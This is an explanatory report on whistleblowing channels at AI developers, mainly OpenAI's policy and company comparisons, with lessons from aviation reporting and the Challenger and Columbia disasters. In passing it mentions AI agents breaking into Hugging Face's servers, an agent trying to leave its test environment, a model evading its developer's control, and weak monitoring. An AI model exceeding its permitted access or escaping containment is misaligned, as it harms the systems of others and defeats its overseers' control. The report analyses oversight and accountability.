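Someone then has to classify the report. OpenAI handles misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns" separately, and the skipped test could be either. An intentional breach of a safety policy is misconduct, while noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework is a safety concern. If the allegation of misconduct is credible, investigators without a conflict of interest collect documents and interview people. A safety concern gets a review that "is not considered a formal investigation." The engineer probably doesn't know whether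 the colleagues skipped the test on purpose, and without an investigation, it's possible that nobody will find out.

OpenAI seems to have solved the technical part of protecting the engineer's identity. It says it cannot access the metadata of anonymous reports, and it can exchange messages with a reporter who stays anonymous. But if only six people knew about the skipped test, all six come under suspicion as soon as Compliance asks about it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit, has also found a gap in the written rules. According to its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), only the policy's appendix for the European Union requires a reporter's consent before the company shares identifying information.

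Compliance reviews the concern with "relevant subject matter experts." The people who understand a test best are often the ones who ran it or agreed to skip it. In its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts graded nine AI companies, OpenAI said its reporting function can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. But when asked how the function gets technical expertise, OpenAI chose only the option of consulting its own AI experts in confidence.

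The decision is the weakest step. Compliance asks whether "the right decision makers" decided with enough information. If an executive knew about the skipped test and accepted the risk, Compliance can close the matter without asking whether the executive was right. The 1969 decision to continue the Tuskegee study could have passed a similar check.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this approach. Safety staff often disagree in good faith, and a compliance officer is in no position to overrule them on a technical question. Compliance can also send a concern to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. But Compliance decides when to do so, and the engineer has no stated right to insist on it.

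OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. The section on safety concerns has no deadlines. In it, OpenAI promises only to follow up and to say when the review is over. There is no appeal, and OpenAI warns that it may not resolve every concern to the employee's "complete satisfaction."

An OpenAI engineer can go to a government body at any point without telling the company, and OpenAI's policy links to the California attorney general's hotline. Outside the EU, the company protects only reports to official bodies, not to journalists, and it lists media leaks and the use of "non-approved communication channels" as misconduct. Its list of outside authorities also leaves out independent evaluators, which matters to employees like Tomek Korbak, the company's contact for METR.

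### What the companies have published

The five American developers differ widely in how much outsiders can check. Some entries below come from the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute, or from scores based on those answers.

| Company | Public document | Who may report | Anonymity | Who handles a report | Going outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Staff, interns, contractors | Yes, with two-way messages | Compliance, which may involve the board's safety committee | Government bodies; the press only in limited cases in the EU |
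| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy only | Staff, board members and apparently research partners | Yes, through an outside service | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | Official bodies; no protection for public disclosure |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct only | Google staff and extended workforce | Not public | Not public | Official bodies and, in some cases, the public |
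| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | Current and former staff, contractors, suppliers | Yes, under a protocol in development | Under that protocol, a governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Official bodies; no protection for public disclosure |
| xAI | None | Not public | Not public | Not public | Government agencies, for imminent threats to public safety |

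Anthropic's published policy covers only its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk. The company has not published its broader internal policy on violations of law and company rules. Its *Voluntary Commitments* page also describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. In February 2026 the company added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which could help people who are unsure of what they have seen.

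According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. A complaint about him would have gone to the president, another founder. Meta has a similar problem because its planned protocol sends every report to the Chief AI Officer, who also has reasons to want models released.

When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked xAI why it had not published its whistleblowing policy, the company replied that the policy applied only to xAI employees. But job candidates would also want to read it, and so would regulators who need to know whether xAI's staff can speak. None of the five companies publishes how many reports it receives or what came of them.

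### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute rated the reporting systems of nine AI companies on 29 features, each from 0 to 10, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral each averaged 0.5 or less.

The gaps among the top three are too small to mean much. For example, OpenAI scored 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy describes it. A score of 10 would raise its average to about 5.6. Google did almost as well as Anthropic even though outsiders cannot read its policy, because the Institute gave credit for what Google said in the survey. AIWI's *AI Companies* page cites an earlier evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that put Google in the bottom three.

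None of the companies got any points for measuring whether its reporting system works, for independent certification, or for checking for retaliation during the year after a case closes. Only Google got points for an appeal process, and it got half of those available. The leading companies have put much more work into receiving reports than into finding out what happens to the people who make them.

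AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. It found that the 2026 version at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it had already begun the revision. However, a company policy may not be legally binding, so a worker dismissed in breach of it may have no claim unless a statute also covers the report.

### The campaign to publish policies

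AIWI began asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies in July 2025, with the support of more than 35 signatories. One company, which The Information did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Anthropic published its own in December 2025, without a scandal prompting it. AIWI calls publication of the policy Level 1. Level 2 means publishing evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, and how many reporters later left the company. No AI developer has reached Level 2, though Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its policy and had earlier given METR some information about how staff used its channel. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases,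 so asking AI developers to do the same is not unusual.

AIWI also interviewed current and former insiders. It reports that a large share did not know about or understand their company's reporting system, and that some suspected using it would be pointless or even a trap. One wrote that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing, so even learning about the channel could draw attention to someone.

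AIWI gives no numbers for these interviews, so they can't show how common such fears are. It has since opened an anonymous survey, developed with Coventry University, for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI. The questions cover their concerns, what stops them from speaking and which channels they would use. AIWI plans to publish a report. People with a grievance may be more likely to respond, and because the survey doesn't require proof of employment, AIWI has to screen out impostors with questions that only insiders should be able to answer.

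### The process SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires large developers to have an internal channel through which covered employees can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The Institute for Law & AI thinks other employees can most likely use it too, but only to report violations of the law.

The company must update the reporter every month on the investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in the report. It must also notify covered employees of their rights. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy does not mention the monthly updates, the quarterly reports to directors, the notice or a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of these things, but an employee could not tell from the policy.

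The quarterly written report may be the most useful part of the law, because directors who receive it would find it harder to claim ignorance, as John McCone did about the CIA's drug tests. But the law does not set a deadline for finishing an investigation, require an outside investigator or oblige directors to act on what they learn.

### Whether internal channels work

Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, tested corporate hotlines in *Paper Versus Practice* (2020) by contacting nearly 250 companies with inquiries about possible misconduct. He found that about a fifth of the companies had some impediment to reporting. His method tests what happens when someone uses a hotline, while most assessments rely on a company's description. It does not test whether companies act on the reports they receive.

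According to AIWI's summary of their 2020 paper, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. Companies with more reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. If the number of reports simply reflected the amount of wrongdoing, companies with more reports should have faced more fines and lawsuits. A plausible explanation is that employees report more when they expect someone to fix the problem, and that early reports let managers act before a regulator does. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and stay out of court for other reasons, so the study can't show that adding a hotline prevents fines.

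A developer that received no safety reports in a year should therefore worry. It is less certain how well the finding applies to AI, because fines and lawsuits measure harm that has already happened and that the law recognizes, and the dangers that most concern AI insiders have mostly not happened yet.

Reporting internally can be risky. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program showing that about 75% of award recipients had first reported inside their company, while 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had reported internally. The two figures describe different groups. If they described the same group, internal reporters would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as people who went straight to the agency (0.95/0.75 divided by 0.05/0.25), but the true ratio could be quite different. A higher rate among internal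 reporters makes sense, because an employer can't punish someone it doesn't know about. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises people to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's lawyers.

That advice may be too broad for AI safety. A skipped test is often easiest to fix from inside the company, within days, before a government office would understand the test's purpose. AIWI more cautiously advises seeing an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern, and asking whether senior managers are likely to be unaware of the problem. If they already know and have accepted it, they mostly learn from an internal report who objects.

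A separate AIWI review examined six AI whistleblowers whose names are public. All six tried internal channels before going outside, and some change at the company followed in every case. The selection problem applies to this set too.

### Official and independent routes outside

California's attorney general is the main outside recipient of reports from most American AI insiders. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* points out that the office must be able to understand and verify a report that a model has evaded its developer's control, then decide how to respond. The office has said it is hiring an AI expert, but if it has few technical staff, it would still have to rely heavily on the company's explanation.

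The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under the AI Act, launched an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki. Transformer suggests that American insiders might take their concerns to Europe if no American office has the expertise. An engineer in San Francisco could presumably send a report, but EU law and SB 53 probably wouldn't protect them. OpenAI's policy is broader, since the company promises not to retaliate for good-faith reports to any government body that enforces laws.

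Some insiders need advice before they need an authority. AIWI connects them with lawyers who work for free and offers grants toward their defense. It also runs Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously ask questions of independent experts they help choose, without revealing confidential information. Kris Hansen could have used something like this at 3M to check her superiors' reassurances about PFOS. Third Opinion works best for questions that can be separated from company secrets. An expert who cannot see the test results may only be able to say what kind of results would be worrying.

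### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator with access to a developer's staff and systems can learn of a problem without anyone filing a report. Employees explain how the tests work, answer follow-up questions and hand over records as part of their jobs. In principle, this makes speaking up easier than any hotline does, because the company has asked them to talk.

The terms of access determine how much of what outside testers find reaches anyone else. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gave outside testers early versions of its GPT-5.5 model and, where they needed it, the model's written reasoning. The longest continuous access it reported was more than two weeks. Testers must keep pre-release findings confidential until OpenAI approves their publication, and OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its own safety reports. Some findings remain internal. METR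 has published its own account of such an evaluation after OpenAI reviewed it, and said the review had not changed its conclusions.

METR and OpenAI have also begun a pilot in which METR regularly assesses risks from automated AI research and loss of control. This is closer than a two-week test to having an evaluator inside the company, because someone who keeps returning can notice when an answer changes.

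Evaluators have weaknesses as a reporting channel because they need the developer's goodwill to get access again, and OpenAI can veto what they publish about unreleased models. OpenAI says it has no financial ties to METR or to the American and British government institutes that test its models, but it did not say the same of its other testers. Gitau and colleagues say an evaluator might see a developer report only its favorable results or mislead a regulator. Whistleblower laws might not protect an evaluator who disclosed this. The developer cannot fire the evaluator, but it can pressure the evaluator's employer. Gitau and colleagues therefore want the federal bill's ban on retaliation to cover any organization whose contract lets it influence the evaluator's work.

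### Aviation's confidential reporting system

Aviation has had a working confidential reporting channel since 1976. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early because the approach instructions were ambiguous. About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

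The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, first collected safety reports itself. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so the FAA asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to take over. Under the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of an incident. NASA's analysts may call to ask for details. They then remove identifying information, return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, and add the account to a public database. If they see a hazard, they alert the FAA and others who can fix it.

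If the FAA later finds that someone who filed a report broke a rule, it will generally not impose a penalty as long as the violation was inadvertent and the person sent in the report within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Two features could transfer to AI easily. One is a recipient with technical expertise and no power to punish. The other is the practice of collecting near misses, such as an AI agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment, and sharing them with every developer. Companies already have to report serious incidents to the state of California, but a near miss that harmed nobody may not qualify, and engineers see far more near misses than serious incidents.

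Removing names would protect reporters much less in AI than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly similar routes in the same aircraft, so an account without names could come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a description of an unusual failure could identify the company and perhaps the team. A public database would have to leave out more detail, or analysts would have to hold reports back until several companies had seen the same problem.

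The incentive to report is also different. Pilots fear the regulator, which can promise not to punish them. AI researchers have no license to lose and mainly fear their employer. The aviation system does not address that fear, because neither NASA nor the FAA protects pilots from retaliation by their airline. An AI version would therefore need companies to promise not to try to identify who filed a report, and a law to enforce that promise.

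The aviation system was also designed for honest mistakes, which airlines and pilots both want to prevent. It is a poor fit for an insider who complains that executives understand a danger and have decided to accept it. A confidential database might have revealed the early signs of the agent break-in at Hugging Face. But it could have done little for the two OpenAI employees who had already told executives about the weak monitoring, because they needed someone with authority over the company to act.

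## Warning signs in a company's culture

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets, did much of what insiders are supposed to do. They put their worries in writing and took them to people with authority. The night before the shuttle *Challenger* flew, they argued for a delay, but their managers overruled them. The next day, January 28, 1986, a seal in one of the boosters failed and *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

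In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015; first published in 1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the decision to launch to years of normalization of deviance. She told Times Higher Education that behavior outsiders see as deviant "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation."

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas, with the second ring as a backup. NASA and Thiokol did not expect the gas to touch the rings. Thiokol had calculated that the joints would close under pressure, but in a 1977 test they opened slightly.

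The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found two memos, from January 1978 and January 1979, in which engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected to the design. The first warned that hot gas leaks could lead to "catastrophic failure." Leon Ray, an engineer, wrote both memos, and John Miller, a branch chief, signed them. The commission found no reply.

In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas eroded an O-ring by 0.053 inches. Engineers began calculating how much damage a ring could withstand. By 1984 they put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA accepted the difference of about 5% as a safety margin, although the original design had allowed for no erosion. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*,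 engineers' repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

In April 1985, a ring in another type of joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. That February, Thiokol had predicted that such a ring would lose at most 0.070 inches. NASA responded with a launch constraint, a formal finding that a problem is serious enough to stop a launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. *Challenger* flew next without a recorded waiver because staff had marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy called an error. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, had recommended closing the problem in December 1985 while he was still working on a repair, and he told the commission he did so "because I was asked to do it."

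Roger Boisjoly, another Thiokol engineer, had sent a memo on July 31, 1985, to the company's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, and four other managers. In the memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, he wrote that a failure could cost lives and asked for a dedicated team. Thiokol created one, but in October Boisjoly complained that managers were not supporting it. That month Robert Ebeling, a manager who worked with the team, began a report with the word "HELP!" He told other members that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. When the commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

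### The night before the launch

The forecast for the Challenger launch site was as low as 18°F. Cold rubber is stiff, and Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, compared sealing the joint with it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest earlier launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F, and soot had blown past the first ring. Participants in a teleconference the evening before the launch told the Presidential Commission that Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, had recommended against launching below 53°F.

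George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not go against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule at the last minute. Others remembered him asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, and he conceded that he might have used some of those words.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Jerry Mason, its senior manager there, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Boisjoly showed the managers photographs of the soot, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint for them. Each stopped when he saw that he was not getting through. Four managers then changed the recommendation. When the call resumed, NASA manager Stanley Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

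Lund later said that Thiokol normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers could not prove it, because earlier seals had held despite damage. Under the usual rule, the same uncertainty would have stopped the launch.

The engineers had a stronger case than they realized. The managers had compared only the flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear pattern with temperature. Across all 24 earlier flights, the seals had heat damage on all four launches with O-rings at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is 35/10,626, or about 1 in 300.

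Reinartz decided not to tell the program's higher officials about the argument. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard at about 5 a.m. that Thiokol's people had raised a concern and resolved it. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. Nobody invited NASA's safety staff to the call. In its chapter on the safety program, the Presidential Commission noted that Marshall's head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle hardware.

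Speaking up is not enough to make an organization safe. At Thiokol, the engineers had to persuade managers whose customer wanted to launch, and their objection did not reach the officials who could have stopped the countdown. Boisjoly, one of the engineers, accepted that managers could overrule engineers after hearing them.

### Columbia

The shuttle *Columbia* broke up on February 1, 2003, as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA had treated foam loss much as it had treated O-ring problems before the *Challenger* accident. The design did not allow for falling foam, but foam had come off one part of the fuel tank on about 10% of the flights with usable images. NASA classed these losses as "in-family," meaning within past experience.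 After a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, managers postponed the deadline for corrective action until after *Columbia*'s flight. The board concluded that the causes of the institutional failure behind *Challenger* had "not been fixed."

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no written record of growing concern about foam like the one Thiokol's engineers had left about O-rings, although engineers did raise concerns during *Columbia*'s last flight. The board disagreed with the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the *Challenger* commission, who had compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. Someone playing Russian roulette knows that death is possible, but NASA staff reviewed one launch at a time, and each decision seemed correct to them. People inside such an organization may therefore sincerely report that nothing is wrong.

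The Columbia finding does not independently confirm Vaughan's theory because, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents. However, the chapter is based on NASA's own records, so others can check it.

### Eight signs to look for

The signs below come from known failures. Nobody has tested them on healthy organizations, so some may be just as common there.

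| Sign | Where it appeared | How to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections get no reply | Schatz's letter about Tuskegee; Miller's memos at NASA | An employee can ask for a dated written decision. A board can sample old objections and count the answers. | Someone answered in person, or had already answered the same point |
| People review their own work | The 1969 Tuskegee meeting, called by the agency running the study | A board can ask who picks the reviewers. An outsider can ask who may edit their report. | Only the people who built the system understand it |
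| Dismissals come without written reasons | No known case in the four historical programs; OpenAI in 2026, by Tomek Korbak's account | A board can compare penalties for similar conduct in other departments. | Privacy, or a likely lawsuit |
| Safety teams disappear or join product teams | Gottlieb's unit shut the CIA's medical office out of MKUltra | An employee can ask who is now able to delay a release. | Safety staff may achieve more beside the engineers |
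| Managers say a rival will do it anyway | Biopreparat | An employee can ask for evidence about the rival. A board can ask what would change if the rival stopped. | It may be true |
| Fewer people have access to the facts | MKUltra; 3M's animal studies | A board can ask whether safety staff lost access. An outside evaluator can compare one visit with the next. | Spies and leaks are real threats |
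| Nobody keeps records | Gottlieb's destroyed files; 3M's advice not to write concerns down | An auditor can pick one past decision and ask for its paperwork. | Routine deletion, or protection of people's privacy |
| No reports ever arrive | Biopreparat; the years of foam loss at NASA | A board can compare the number with similar companies and send a test report. | Managers fix problems before anyone needs a hotline |

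The third sign has the weakest historical support. The nearest case in the four programs is Kris Hansen's reassignment at 3M.

A warning sign is less worrying if healthy organizations often show it too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 organizations hide a serious danger and that 80% of those show a particular sign. If 30% of the other 950 also show it, 325 organizations have the sign, but only 40 of them, or 12%, hide a serious danger. If only 5% of the healthy ones show it, that share is about 46%. Nobody knows whether 30% or 5% is closer to the true rate for these eight signs.

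Several signs together are weaker evidence than they seem, because one cause can produce many of them. A company protecting valuable designs from spies would restrict access, keep some decisions out of shared files and perhaps receive few reports. A sudden change is usually more informative. A fall from 40 reports a year to two, just after a dismissal, needs explaining, whereas a steady two a year may not.

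### What the public can see at AI developers

The best public evidence about AI companies concerns who checks their work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, drawn largely from practice in high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive role that resembles a dedicated risk officer's.

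These grades measure what companies have written, so a company could have good auditors but still lose points for not mentioning them. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best practices in its competitors' policies would score 54%, so inexperience does not fully explain the gaps.

Several of the policies measure a company's risk relative to its competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards weaken across the industry, since each company can point to the others. The argument about rivals is easier to check here than in the Soviet Union, because anyone can use a competitor's released models, though not its unreleased ones. Managers who race only because others do should welcome limits that bind everyone, so a company that cites its rivals but opposes any such limit probably has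 other reasons for racing.

Outsiders can also see part of a company's record-keeping. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments when they revised their policies, without clear justification. Anyone can save each version of a policy and compare them, but only the company knows why it made a change. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat from a commitment.

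The public evidence on unanswered objections is mixed. The two OpenAI employees who warned about weak monitoring were told that the tests had to move fast, so a board that only counted replies would have found nothing wrong. A board should also ask whether the reply addressed the danger or only the schedule, since Thiokol's managers also heard Boisjoly's objections.

Less evidence is available on the other signs. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 fear that it is restricting outside evaluators. The evaluators could check this by recording how long they had access and which staff they could question, then comparing those records with their next visit. The companies do not publish the number of internal reports, so only their directors can tell whether it is suspiciously low.

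### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) and CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* relied on the same report, so they do not corroborate it.

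An OpenAI spokesperson said on August 18, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," according to an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

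In both accounts, separate senior people now handle biological and cyber risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team since February, has moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. The accounts differ mainly on whether this still amounts to a team and where its members sit. The newspaper reported that responsibility went to staff within existing teams. If the leaders all answer to the head of safety, as OpenAI says, the change looks more like a reorganization of the safety department than a transfer of safety work to product teams.

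OpenAI's history makes the suspicion understandable. It had already dissolved its superalignment team and its AGI Readiness team, which dealt with preparing for human-level AI. Some accounts overstate the pattern by also counting the Mission Alignment team as a lost safety team. According to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, that team had six or seven people, and the company described it as a support function to help staff and the public understand its mission.

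Spreading safety work across teams can also be reasonable. TNW points out that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, while specialists who work beside the engineers see problems earlier. CTech quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, promising "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development." But specialists may end up answering to the people whose work they check, as the head of reliability did at Marshall.

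In OpenAI's favor, it slowed work on its next model in early August, after the reported breakup, because the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. Someone at OpenAI could therefore still delay a model, but the company has not said who. It could settle much of the dispute by naming that person and saying whether an executive responsible for shipping products could have reversed the decision.
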